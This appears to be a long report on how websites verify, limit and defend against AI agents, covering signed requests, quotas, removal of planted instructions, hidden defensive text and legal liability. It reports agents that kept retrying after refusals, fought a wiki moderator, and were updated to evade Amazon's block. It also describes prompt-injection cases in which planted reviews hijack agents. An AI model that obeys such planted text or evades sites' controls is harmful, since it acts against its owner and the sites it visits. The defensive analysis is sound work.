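Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025, lets a company sign its agents' requests so that sites can check where they come from. It uses a pair of matching keys. Only the private key can produce a signature, but anyone can check one with the public key, so the company can publish that key safely. The current version of the protocol is Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, whose authors work for Cloudflare and Google. If a Muse agent visited the hotel in Rome with a signed request, the process would go like this:

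1. Meta creates the two keys and publishes the public one at a known address on a domain it controls.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software signs a short text with the private key. The text includes the hotel's domain, the address of Meta's public key, and the times when the signature was made and will expire.
3. The software sends the request with three extra headers, which contain the signature, a description of what it covers and the address of the public key.
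4. The hotel's server, or a company that filters traffic for it, fetches the public key and keeps a copy for later visits. It checks that the signature matches this request and has not expired.
5. The hotel applies its own policy. It might let Meta's agents search for rooms, for example, but allow them only 1,000 searches an hour between them.

Sometimes the hotel can't fetch the key, perhaps because Meta's server is down. Meunier and Major advise sites to classify such a request as unverified, separately from requests with valid or invalid signatures. They also warn sites not to draw conclusions from a missing signature, because most web requests have none.

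### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that somebody with the right private key signed the request, and that the matching public key was at the stated address. According to Meunier and Major, it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. If the address is on a domain that the hotel knows to be Meta's, the hotel can reasonably conclude that the request came from Meta's systems. If the hotel doesn't recognise the domain, it learns only that this is the same visitor as last time.

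A dishonest company can abandon one address and start again with another. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest visitors who want sites to recognise them.

In its minimal form, the signature covers the hotel's domain but not the particular page or the contents of a form, so anyone who got hold of a signed request could reuse the signature on another page of the same site until it expired. Encryption normally hides requests from outsiders, but companies that relay the traffic may be able to see them. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours, and Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to Rijo. A stolen private key is a bigger problem, because the protocol has no way to revoke it. Meta could remove the matching public key from its server, but sites would keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key until they refreshed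 their copies of the public key.

A signature also can't show that an agent is following its owner's wishes. The hijacked agent that cancelled its owner's room on 3 June would have sent a valid signed request, because the platform's software signs whatever request the model's tool call produces. The hotel could at least have used the signature to identify which platform to ask for logs. Liivak (2026), in *The infrastructure that makes agent-compatible public services possible*, gives an example with no attacker, in which an agent with valid credentials and its owner's permission applies for a benefit the owner isn't entitled to. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, says the new identity systems identify a visitor without establishing whether a site should let it in.

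Signatures have a practical drawback for sites too, because one key may cover millions of owners. If one Muse owner uses the agent to harass a forum, blocking Meta's key would shut out all the others. Cloudflare has started to offer its customers an identifier called a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*).

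In the same week, Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) announced a coalition to develop open standards for showing whom an agent works for, something Web Bot Auth does not cover. Cloudflare has not named the coalition's other members, so it is hard to tell how much support the idea has.

### Who signs and who checks

Web Bot Auth is already in use, although it is still a draft. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group for it in October 2025. The group aimed to submit a finished specification by 30 April 2026, according to the explainer *web-bot-auth*. The group adopted the draft only on 1 September, and Meunier and Major may still change it before it becomes a standard.

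Companies began supporting the protocol without waiting for the working group. Cloudflare added signatures to its verified bots programme in July 2025, and Vercel, Shopify and Stytch have also released support. The companies that run agents have adopted it less evenly.

| Agent or service | Use of signatures |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | Signs its requests |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Signs browser traffic with one key for the whole service, with separate keys for customers planned |
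| Google-Agent | Signs some requests, as an experiment |
| Meta's Muse | Has signed a small number of requests since about 12 October 2026 |

Google advises sites to keep checking addresses by default and to use signatures as a supplement. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, reports that Jérôme Segura of DataDome, which sells bot detection, noticed Muse's signatures in web traffic, which Meta had not announced. Before then, Muse did not identify itself to sites, and Arkose Labs, another seller of bot detection, classed it among well-meaning agents that don't disclose what they are. Most of Muse's traffic probably still fits that category.

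OpenClaw fits the scheme badly because there is nobody to hold a common key for all its agents. Each owner could publish a key, but Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person would let sites track that person.

### Limits that work on any visitor

A site can limit the action instead of the visitor. Loosemore recommends spending caps, permissions that expire, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo the action. These work just as well when the site hasn't detected an agent, but they have to run on the site's own server. PPC Land's *Cloudflare Gateway blocks MCP calls that bypass approved portals* notes that, in business software, a user can't get round a server's control by switching programs, but the control protects only servers that have it.

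The simplest limit is a quota, such as 60 searches an hour or five posts a day. How well it works depends on whether the site counts requests by address, by account or in total. A quota for each address would barely have restricted hrbrmstr's visitor, which averaged seven requests per address. A quota for each account is harder to avoid if opening an account takes some effort. No agent can avoid a quota for the whole site, but one busy agent can use it up for everyone.

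The site also has to count the requests it refuses, because agents may keep retrying after a refusal. *Where the check lives* reports that in the CapScope tests of narrow permissions, agents attempted a planted attack in 34 runs and kept retrying after a refusal in 27 of them. Making the visitor wait longer after each refusal would keep these retries from burdening the site.

A site can issue an access token with limited rights to customers who want to connect an agent openly. The hotel might offer one that can view bookings for 30 days but never cancel them. A hijacked agent couldn't use this token to cancel a booking, however persuasive the planted instruction was. In April 2026, Cloudflare made similar tokens, limited to particular resources, generally available for its own services, along with automated revocation. Tokens don't restrict an agent that signs in through the browser with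 its owner's password, so the hotel would have to restrict cancellations there as well.

A site can ask the customer to confirm a request through a second channel. This protects the customer only if the agent can't use that channel. Email is often a bad choice because an agent with access to the inbox could open the site's message and click the link itself. A fingerprint prompt in an app on the customer's phone is much safer, provided the agent doesn't control the phone.

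A delay helps when nobody answers. The hotel could accept a cancellation at once but hold the room for 24 hours and text the guest. A guest who didn't want to cancel could then restore the booking with one reply. The hotel loses a day when it might have sold the room, so it might hold rooms only when the stay is more than a week away. Similarly, a forum could hide a post instead of deleting it, so that a moderator can reverse a mistake.

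A site can get early warning of agents from a decoy, which is a page or endpoint that no genuine visitor has reason to use. Any request to it suggests that a program is exploring where it shouldn't. Agents called Epoch AI's decoy thousands of times an hour, so anyone watching it would have known within minutes that something was wrong. Decoys don't stop agents, and they miss any agent that uses only the site's ordinary pages.

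Sites can also charge agents for access. Cloudflare announced wallets for agents on 4 August 2026. *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (Manic, 2026) describes this as extending paid access from crawlers to any visitor and any resource. Agents do not have to identify themselves. At one cent per request, the charge is trivial for an owner who wants one page, but 200,000 requests in a day would cost $2,000, which the owner would at least notice. However, a public statistics office may not want to charge anyone for public data.

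### Signed permission to pay

Payments need more than a signed request, because a shop has to know that the owner agreed to the particular purchase. In October 2025, Cloudflare, Visa and Mastercard built two payment schemes, Trusted Agent Protocol and Agent Pay, on the same foundation as Web Bot Auth. Rijo reports that one of these schemes was later used for the first card payment by an agent in the Netherlands. Loosemore says such schemes combine a signed instruction, a tightly restricted means of payment and a proper record.

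Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses "mandates", which are signed records of what an owner has authorised. Owners who are present can approve the exact basket and price. If they will be away, they can sign conditions in advance, such as a price limit, and the agent can buy only within those conditions.

For the hotel in Lisbon, the agent's owner might authorise one three-night booking in May for up to €450 in total, with the permission expiring on Friday. If a planted review persuaded the agent to book a room at €400 a night, the payment would fail because the €1,200 total exceeded the limit. But if the review led the agent to book a bad hotel at €145 a night, the payment would go through with a valid authorisation. The hotel could then prove that the agent's owner had agreed to the terms, which would help the hotel in a dispute and leave the agent's owner with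 the bad room.

Loosemore doesn't know whether the approach will work for benefits, health, housing or complaints. A payment is unusually easy to check because it has an amount and a recipient. An owner can't set a numerical limit on what an agent may say in a complaint to the council.

### What limits would have done for the German wiki

The German wiki that OpenAI's agents filled with links shows how these limits would work for one volunteer. Townsend's three-month total works out to about 170 to 200 edits a day. If the moderator had half an hour a day and needed 30 seconds to check each edit, they could check 60 a day. At 200 edits a day, the backlog would grow by 140 every day.

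The workload was also above average in the worst week, when the agents made about 13,000 edits. Checking those at the same speed would have taken more than 15 hours a day. Townsend reports that the agents also resisted removal, using their posts to fight the moderator, so deleting edits one at a time would not have worked.

| Limit | What it would have changed | Cost to other users |
|---|---|---|
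| Five edits a day for each new account | Agents would have needed about 370 accounts to match their worst week | Slows down an enthusiastic newcomer |
| 50 edits a day for all new accounts together | Checking would have taken at most 25 minutes a day | Agents could use up the whole quota |
| Approval before an edit appears | Agents could not have shared answers through the public pages | Newcomers wait for the moderator |
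| Undo by account or date | The moderator could have removed hundreds of edits in one step | Some good edits might disappear too |
| Email alert for any edit | The moderator might have noticed on 24 May instead of 2 June | Almost none on a dormant wiki |
| Block on one operator's signed requests | All signed edits from that company would have stopped | Also stops its well-behaved agents |

For a dormant wiki, the best combination is probably an alert, approval for new accounts and a site-wide quota on the approval queue. The quota keeps the reviewing work within half an hour a day, and approval removes the agents' main reason to post. Few people would mind the delay, because few people edit the wiki. On a busy wiki with hundreds of genuine newcomers a day, the same quota would be harmful.

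A block on signed requests might have had no effect, because it works only if the company signs traffic from its agents in training as well as from its products. If OpenAI had signed both, the moderator would also have known in June where to complain.

### What the limits cost

Tests that look for human behaviour will sometimes reject people. Suppose 5% of a shop's 10,000 daily visitors are agents, and the shop blocks 90% of them along with 2% of the people. It will block 450 agents and 190 people, so about 30% of the visitors it blocks will be people. People whose browsing looks unusual, such as those who use a keyboard instead of a mouse, would be blocked most often. Decoys can also catch people who use screen readers, which may announce a link that the site has hidden only from view. A confirmation that needs a smartphone shuts out customers who don't have one.

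Some of those people may rely on agents because the ordinary service is too hard to use. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, warn that when governments try to limit surges in demand, they have to weigh the risk of making access less fair. Loosemore reports that in one Dutch municipality, objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. These objections came from people using AI, not from agents acting alone. A daily cap on objections would have protected the municipality's staff but also turned away homeowners with a good case.

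Anti-abuse systems also disadvantage legitimate agents. *reCAPTCHA and agents*, a presentation prepared for the IETF working group, describes agents as "guilty by association" because these systems treat automation as a warning sign. Sites may treat an agent that identifies itself honestly worse than one that passes for a person. If sites block every signed agent, companies will have less reason to sign theirs.

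To stop someone from returning under a new name after reaching a limit, a site needs a lasting way to recognise them, which can conflict with their privacy. Cloudflare describes a trilemma, summarised in sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), in which a system for limiting visitors can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but only any two of these at once. A small forum that wants neither identity checks nor a central service has to accept that a banned visitor can come back. An identifier such as a hashed user ID lets a site hold an account responsible without being given its owner's name, but if several sites received the same identifier, they could combine what they knew about that person.

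### Who decides which agents to trust

A small site will probably leave signature checking to the company that filters its traffic, which gives that company a lot of influence over which agents can use the web. Cloudflare is the clearest case, since it proposed Web Bot Auth, employs one of the draft's two authors and sells the checking to sites.

Cloudflare's *The age of agents* sets three conditions for a "signed agent": end users must generally direct it, its requests must have signatures that Cloudflare has validated, and it must comply with Cloudflare's policy. Agent Community, an online group for people working with agents, objects that developers have to apply and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and that Cloudflare removes agents from its list if they become inactive. The group calls this both quality control for paying customers and gatekeeping for the wider web. The minimum is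 a particular problem for new agents, which may be unable to attract users until sites admit them.

AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026) reports that Cloudflare lets site owners allow each supported personal agent, block it, or block it only on pages with adverts. But these choices cover only agents that Cloudflare supports, and many sites will keep their default setting.

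The protocol doesn't require a gatekeeper, because any site can fetch a public key and check a signature without an agreement with Cloudflare or the agent's operator. A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish a standard description of their agents, including their purpose and how many requests to expect. A site could then compare an agent's behaviour with that description, or rely on a list compiled by someone other than Cloudflare. The moderator of a small wiki would still have to choose a list, and the easiest choice will usually be the one the site's network company already provides.

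## How a site can clean its pages and address agents directly

Once a site admits an agent, the agent reads whatever is on the page. The site can try to keep its pages free of instructions planted by strangers, which protects visiting agents and any other site a hijacked agent might harm. It can also write to agents itself, to tell them what they may do or drive them away. Some sites do this openly, while others hide instructions in their pages, much as attackers do.

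### Removing hidden text and labelling the rest

Cleaning matters most for sites that publish other people's listings. In the Common Crawl pages, Khodayari and colleagues found 2,124 planted instructions in material such as job adverts and marketplace listings, all on 25 hosts, an average of 85 per host. They found 220 in comments and other user contributions, spread over 81 hosts.

A site can start by removing text that human visitors can't see. The simplest way is to accept only plain text in reviews and profiles, so that contributors can't control its colour, size or position. Plain text can still contain visible instructions and invisible characters. A site can't simply delete all the invisible characters, because Persian and Hindi use some of them to control how letters join.

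A site that lets contributors format their text has to decide what counts as hidden. Khodayari and colleagues counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines set for ordinary text. Many sites use paler text that most people can still read, so a filter with this threshold would delete harmless words. Sighted visitors don't normally see image descriptions either, and the researchers found an instruction planted in one. But blind visitors depend on these descriptions, so a site should scan them instead of removing them.

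A site can also label user contributions so that an agent can tell the hotel's check-in rules from a guest's review. But the agent's software may drop the label when converting the page to text, and the model may ignore a label it does receive. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) tested a similar safeguard by warning models that everything retrieved from a site was untrusted. Adding one of the site's own directives still raised the share of answers that followed that directive by nearly seven percentage points, about as much as without the warning.

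### Scanning new posts

Scanning posts before publication can catch visible instructions too, but it can also flag the many posts that only discuss planted instructions. That is why most matches in Google's scan of the web were educational or otherwise harmless.

Khodayari and colleagues confirmed about half of their matches (15,387 of 31,206). A site that scans its users' posts will probably get a higher share of false alarms, because the confirmed matches include thousands in response headers, which users can't write. Without the headers, about 70% of the matches in Common Crawl were false alarms. Unit 42's article on planted instructions, for example, opens with a visible notice asking AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them. A crude filter could wrongly flag both the notice and the examples.

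A site could have a model pick out passages that seem out of place, as Google did, but Khodayari and colleagues warn that the model may obey the text it is checking. Models can also flag harmless text. Chen, Chen and Karray used a small model to sort text that sites sent only to agents, and it flagged 177 sites, mostly for block notices and sign-in prompts. After checking these and other suspicious passages by hand, the researchers were left with four.

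Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when planted instructions are rare. If a site received 10,000 reviews a day and ten contained planted instructions, the best filter in Dash and colleagues' tests would catch about seven of the ten and flag 100 harmless reviews. The site could keep flagged reviews visible to people and leave them out of what it sends to agents, so a false alarm would do the reviewer very little harm.

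Adverts are harder to scan because an advertising network often chooses them as the page loads. The site has to rely on the network's checks or omit adverts from the version for agents.

Deleting a planted instruction may not protect agents immediately either. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) tested AI search services on pages the researchers controlled. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI stored copies of pages and used them to answer other people's questions. After a page changed, answers could reflect the old version for 30 minutes to more than a day. Sites can specify how long a copy stays valid, but the three services largely ignored these limits.

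### A separate version for agents

A site can avoid much of this work by building a version for agents from its own records. The hotel in Lisbon could list prices, free dates, cancellation terms and average ratings, and leave out everything its guests wrote. An agent that used this list would never see the planted review, but it could still receive a manipulated rating. An agent's owner who wants to know whether the rooms are noisy also needs the reviews. The hotel could have a model summarise them, but that model would have to read the planted text.

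Some sites offer agents their pages in Markdown, a simple text format. Converting a page to Markdown does not by itself make it safe, because a straight conversion keeps the reviews, including any malicious instructions in them. It may also remove signs that someone hid a passage.

Agents must also be able to read the special version. None of the services Chen, Canini and colleagues tested could read content that appears only after a page runs JavaScript, and xAI's service read only the first half megabyte of a page. A short, static file is therefore the safest choice. Muse and Dots can still open the ordinary page in a browser, so a site must also clean that page to protect them.

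If a site sends a page only to agents, the agents' owners can't easily check it. Chen, Chen and Karray compared what 4,705 popular sites sent to declared AI agents and to an otherwise identical browser. Only four sites addressed AI systems in text that the browser didn't receive. Two of these had documentation for coding agents, and one had an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, sent agents a page with a bank's sponsored text. It didn't show this text to people or to Google's search crawler. An owner who saw only the agent's answer could not have known that an advertiser had contributed to it. Sites can avoid this problem by putting the version for agents at an address that anyone can open.

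### Orders that sites hide on purpose

Many of the instructions Khodayari and colleagues found were defensive. About half of the 4,093 instructions meant to protect data concerned personal information, and these were spread over 1,501 hosts. Most of the others asserted copyright and were on 357 hosts. The researchers think larger publishers were responsible for many of the copyright instructions.

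Most of the 3,096 instructions meant to identify AI bots were challenges that asked any AI system reading the text to include a particular phrase in its reply. An employer might hide such a request in a job advert and look for the phrase in applications. The other 598, found on only 41 pages, were traps that told an agent to do something that would reveal it, such as contact a certain address.

The challenge can show that a model processed the advert, but not that the applicant left the whole application to the model. Someone who wrote an application and had an AI system polish it could fail. A blind applicant whose screen reader read out the hidden request might include the phrase in good faith. The challenge also misses every agent that ignores the request, so an application without the phrase may still have come from an agent.

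Nearly all these defensive texts were written to replace the agent's task rather than state a rule, which makes them look like attacks to an agent's software. Khodayari and colleagues found attempts to replace the task in 4,081 of the 4,093 data-protection instructions and 3,031 of the 3,096 meant to identify bots.

Google found gentler examples, in which site authors asked AI systems to add useful context to summaries. It also found a page that lured AI readers to a decoy that sent them endless text. The author presumably hoped to waste the visitors' resources, but Google doesn't report whether any agent got stuck. If one did, its owner or platform would pay for the wasted computing.

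### How well protective text works

In *PIIGuard*, Liu, Zha and Chen (2026) tried to stop AI assistants from giving out a reporter's name, phone number, email and postal address. They created 900 news pages with invented contact details and used an automated search to find hidden text that made models withhold those details. They then tested the best versions of the text on 100 pages they had set aside.

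When the researchers gave the page's code directly to a model, the text protected at least 97% of the details with all three models. When models fetched the pages through their normal browsing tools, protection ranged from about 6% to 100%, depending on the model and the text's position, because some browsing software removed the text before the model could read it. When another model first removed suspicious content from the page, protection ranged from 10.5% to 86%. An older method, which told the model to scramble the characters in its answer, protected none of the details with GPT-5.4-nano and at most 30% with GPT-5.4-mini.

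The hidden text barely affected answers to questions about the news article. But the researchers did not test whether it could keep a harasser from getting the reporter's number without also blocking a reader with a tip, and it would presumably have blocked both.

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025), since updated with newer models, measured this kind of side effect. The study gave agents 550 prompts for harmful tasks on test websites, such as collecting contact details or looking for security holes. The second page each agent opened contained one of four texts meant to stop it. On average, the texts stopped between 3.7% and 47.1% of the agents that hadn't already refused the task. The study then tested the same texts on GPT-5.2 agents doing 250 harmless tasks.

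| Text on the page | Harmful tasks the text stopped (GPT-5.2) | Harmless tasks completed (GPT-5.2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| Direct order to stop | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| Text found by automated search | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Legal notice | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| Computer-generated string of characters | 6.1% | 48.4% |

Suppose 1,000 agents visit a site and ten of them have harmful tasks. At these rates, the text found by automated search would stop about five of the ten but also ruin roughly 560 legitimate tasks. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting such text to sensitive pages, such as payment forms and bulk downloads. This would ruin fewer legitimate tasks, although an owner's agent may have good reason to visit a payment form.

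Unlike the other texts, the legal notice was ordinary prose addressed to both people and agents. It cited computer-misuse laws and described automated access as unauthorized, so a harmless agent that stopped was respecting the site's stated wishes. A site that wants no agents might accept this, but a shop that wants their business would not. The notice also worked worst on the agents a site would most want to stop, with almost no effect on a model whose safety training someone had removed.

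These figures probably make the texts look more effective than they are, because the researchers made sure that every agent saw one unless it had already refused the task. They also ran each test only once.

Altering a page's content affects agents much more reliably than giving them orders. Chen, Chen and Karray had six models answer questions using the version of a page that a site served to agents, then compared the answers with those based on the version served to browsers. When the agents' version was shorter, answers differed materially 61 to 78 percentage points more often than between two ordinary browser visits. When the site had replaced some of the content, the increase was 31 to 60 points. With no order to resist and no second copy to compare, the agent gives its owner an incomplete or false answer.

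### The dispute over hidden instructions

People who defend hidden instructions argue that a site's operator has little control over the agents that visit it. A newspaper, for example, can't change how ChatGPT works or add a filter to somebody else's agent. Liu and colleagues put their defence in the page because the page is the only part of the process that the site's owner can edit. Operators can also point out that some agents ignore robots.txt, and that an operator who takes job applications has a legitimate interest in knowing whether a person wrote them.

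The harm to innocent owners is the best-documented objection. Lee and colleagues describe the direct order and the legal notice as a denial of service, because both stopped almost every harmless agent along with the harmful ones. Disabled people may be harmed more than others. Marro, Chan and colleagues (*Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, 2026) warn that blocking all agents also blocks accessibility tools built on language models. Their warning is about refusals and CAPTCHAs, but a text that stops every agent would stop these tools too. None of these studies measured the effect on disabled users.

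Critics also object that hidden instructions would get agents used to following instructions from web pages. A model can't reliably tell whether a hidden instruction comes from an operator protecting a phone number or from a stranger trying to misuse an account. Protective text would work dependably only if developers made their models more likely to follow hidden instructions. Gavish writes that Google is instead continuously improving its models' resistance to them.

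This suggests that protective text will become less effective as models improve, but the evidence is mixed. On the same web pages, Liu and colleagues' best-placed text protected 76.5% of contact details with GPT-5.4-nano and 99.5% with the more capable GPT-5.4-mini. They conclude that better models follow embedded instructions more reliably. But this comparison covers only two small models from one family, and in OpenAI's own tests, attacks succeeded far less often against GPT-6 Astra than against its predecessor.

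Both trends could continue if models learn to judge an instruction by what it asks for. A model might refuse an order to send money but agree to withhold a private phone number. The newspaper could then make its request openly and would gain nothing by hiding it. It could also replace the number with a contact form, which would keep the number from every agent, whether or not the agent follows instructions.

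### Terms that anyone can read

The most common open method is a file called llms.txt, which gives language models a short guide to a site. Chen, Chen and Karray found one on 1,144 of 6,648 popular domains, or 17%. About 70 sites used it to influence what models say, for instance by telling them which products to recommend. In tests with 118 questions about 59 sites, these files raised the share of answers that followed a site's directives by nearly seven points. So open directives, including self-serving ones, have some influence on models' answers. But the researchers gave the models the text of the file, so the test doesn't show how many agents would have fetched it.

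A guide of this kind doesn't specify what an agent may do on the site. Other proposals, such as AIPref, cover what AI companies may do with a site's data but not which buttons an agent may press. Marro and colleagues propose that sites set these permissions in a file called agent-permissions.json. A site could use it to limit an agent to ten posts an hour, require human confirmation before certain steps, ask agents to mark their accounts as bots, or direct them to an interface made for programs. Compliance would be voluntary, but Marro and colleagues suspect that many agents would follow such rules if given the chance, which would let sites concentrate on blocking the rest.

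*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a stricter file, agents.txt, with separate terms for personal agents, paying subscribers, crawlers that collect training data, and malicious bots. The site's server would enforce the terms that match the identity and purpose an agent declares, but a malicious bot won't declare itself as one. Honest agents may also hesitate to identify themselves, since doing so can get them refused. In Chen, Chen and Karray's tests from a university network, 61% of the refusals given to declared AI agents disappeared when the same program claimed to be the Chrome browser.

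How agents treat existing rules gives some idea of how they might treat new ones. In Chen, Canini and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's page-fetching software read robots.txt before nearly every page request, while OpenAI's and xAI's never requested it. When the test site returned an error and asked visitors to wait before trying again, no service waited as asked. Many platforms would therefore have to change their software before a new file made much difference.

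Sites don't consistently follow the rules they publish in robots.txt, so an agent that reads those rules learns little about what a site will allow. Of the sites whose robots.txt disallowed agents that fetch pages for a user, 62% still served them. And 88% of the refusals these agents received came from sites whose robots.txt didn't disallow them. Often a network company such as Cloudflare or Akamai enforced the refusal.

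The gardening forum where a Dot posted the same question in ten discussions could limit each account to one new question a day and require a label on any question an agent wrote. Publishing the rule would let a well-behaved agent plan its posts to follow it, and enforcing the daily limit on the server would stop an agent that never reads the rule from posting the other nine copies that day.

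## Who answers for what an agent does on someone else's site

A forum loses little if its server stops an agent after one question, but other sites could lose money. Suppose an agent reads an instruction that an attacker planted in a review on a travel site. Two weeks later, it uses its owner's account to make 40 reservations that the owner did not want at a hotel in Rome. The hotel turns other guests away and loses €6,000. It could seek compensation from the attacker, the owner, the company behind the agent platform, the maker of the model or the travel site that carried the review.

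### Whom the hotel could sue

The law is clearest about the attacker, who meant to do harm. Most countries make it a crime to deliberately interfere with someone else's computer system, and the hotel could also claim damages. But the hotel would have to find the attacker first, and its own records show only a regular guest's login.

The owner is easy to find and has a contract with the hotel. If the account's terms make customers responsible for all activity on it, the hotel can hold the owner to them as far as consumer law allows. Without such a term, the hotel would have to show that the owner was careless. That would be easier if the owner had left OpenClaw's control panel open to the internet than if they had used Muse with its standard settings.

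The platform's company and the model maker never agreed to the hotel's terms. The hotel could accuse them of negligence, but courts in the US and England are generally reluctant to award damages for negligence that causes only financial loss, such as the hotel's €6,000. The companies' safety reports could help either side, because they show both that a company knew its model sometimes obeys planted instructions and that it said so publicly.

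New EU rules on defective products explicitly cover software and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They compensate only individuals, so the hotel couldn't claim under them. They also exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so they may not cover OpenClaw.

The travel site has a strong defence if a guest wrote the review. In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally shields sites from liability for what their users post. EU law protects a host until it learns of unlawful material and fails to act. Neither rule protects a site operator who wrote the instruction. Operators wrote about four-fifths of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl.

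### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

US courts have begun to decide whether a company breaks the law when its agent, with no attacker involved, uses a site that has refused it. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose Assistant can shop through a customer's Amazon account. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise this. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's requests in a way that would have let Amazon block them, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

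Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update to evade it (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). On 31 October, Amazon's lawyer demanded that Perplexity stop using Comet's agents to "covertly intrude" into its store (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued a few days later under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

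According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon had to show under the federal law that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. An earlier case, Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), supported Amazon's position. In that case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, held that a site could withdraw a company's access even if users had willingly shared their passwords with that company (Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026)).

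On 9 March 2026, a district judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the appeals court paused the order before it took effect. The appeals court lifted the order on 4 August.

WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the appeals judges' reasoning. They found that Perplexity did not communicate directly with Amazon's servers, because the Assistant sent screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity, Perplexity sent back instructions, and only the customer's browser contacted Amazon. They also concluded that the customer was accessing Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, rather than Perplexity using the Assistant as a tool to access them.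 Because the CFAA is also a criminal law, the judges resolved its ambiguities in the defendant's favour, and they worried that Amazon's interpretation could make its customers criminals.

The ruling is narrow. The judges assessed Amazon's chances of winning on two claims but did not decide the case, and they wrote that they did not "establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left other kinds of claim open and, as McCarthy (2026) points out in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, did not extend the ruling to other facts. In comments below that article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and runs the blog that published it, quotes a footnote in which the judges wrote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

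The appeals court rejected another request from Amazon on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the district court on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. The August ruling depended on those servers never contacting Amazon's, so evidence that they did could revive the hacking claim. But Constantin says Amazon is now relying on contract law instead.

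### What the ruling means for other agents

Muse and Dots may get less protection from the ruling than Comet does. Cooley warns that an agent carries more legal risk if it doesn't go through the customer's own computer, and Muse and Dots browse from computers run by Meta and OpenAI. Greater autonomy may also increase the risk. The judges noted that Comet's Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). An always-on agent still depends on its owner's instructions, but it can start on a schedule weeks after the owner last gave any.

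OpenClaw usually runs on its owner's computer, as Comet does. The foundation behind OpenClaw may therefore be less exposed to a hacking claim than Meta is, even though Meta can do far more to stop a harmful agent.

No customer directed the agents in OpenAI's training and testing incidents. OpenAI set their tasks, so it couldn't argue that somebody else had accessed the sites. But most of the data was public, and the Ninth Circuit held in hiQ v. LinkedIn (2022) that collecting public data probably isn't access "without authorization". The intrusion into Australia's health system is more serious, and Australian law would apply there.

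Sites could also sue for trespass to chattels, a claim for interfering with someone's property. The Perplexity ruling left this claim open, but California's Supreme Court had narrowed it in Intel v. Hamidi (2003), a case about a former employee who sent mass emails to Intel's staff. The emails hadn't damaged or slowed Intel's computers, and the court didn't accept the staff's lost time as a substitute for that kind of harm. Under that rule, the moderator of the German wiki would have a weak claim because the main loss was time. The US Department of Education would also have a weak claim because it saw no effect on its services from 200,000 requests.

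OpenAI's internal review, which SecurityWeek reported, can establish what its agents did. It can't decide whether OpenAI owes anyone compensation.

### What a site's terms can do

Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that the agent's access violated Amazon's conditions, "to which our customers have agreed". *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that those conditions require agents to identify themselves in their requests. Amazon also objected that Muse appeared to store customers' passwords and collected data from their accounts. Meta says the agent can't see the passwords.

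Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, so it has both a commercial and a security reason to keep them out. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

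The terms give Amazon a contract claim against its customers, but not automatically against Meta. Amazon could close customers' accounts, but it is unlikely to want to sue them for shopping there. It might argue that the company behind an agent induced customers to break their contracts, another kind of claim the appeals court did not decide. The owner of a small public site may not even have a contract claim, because visitors without accounts may never have agreed to any terms.

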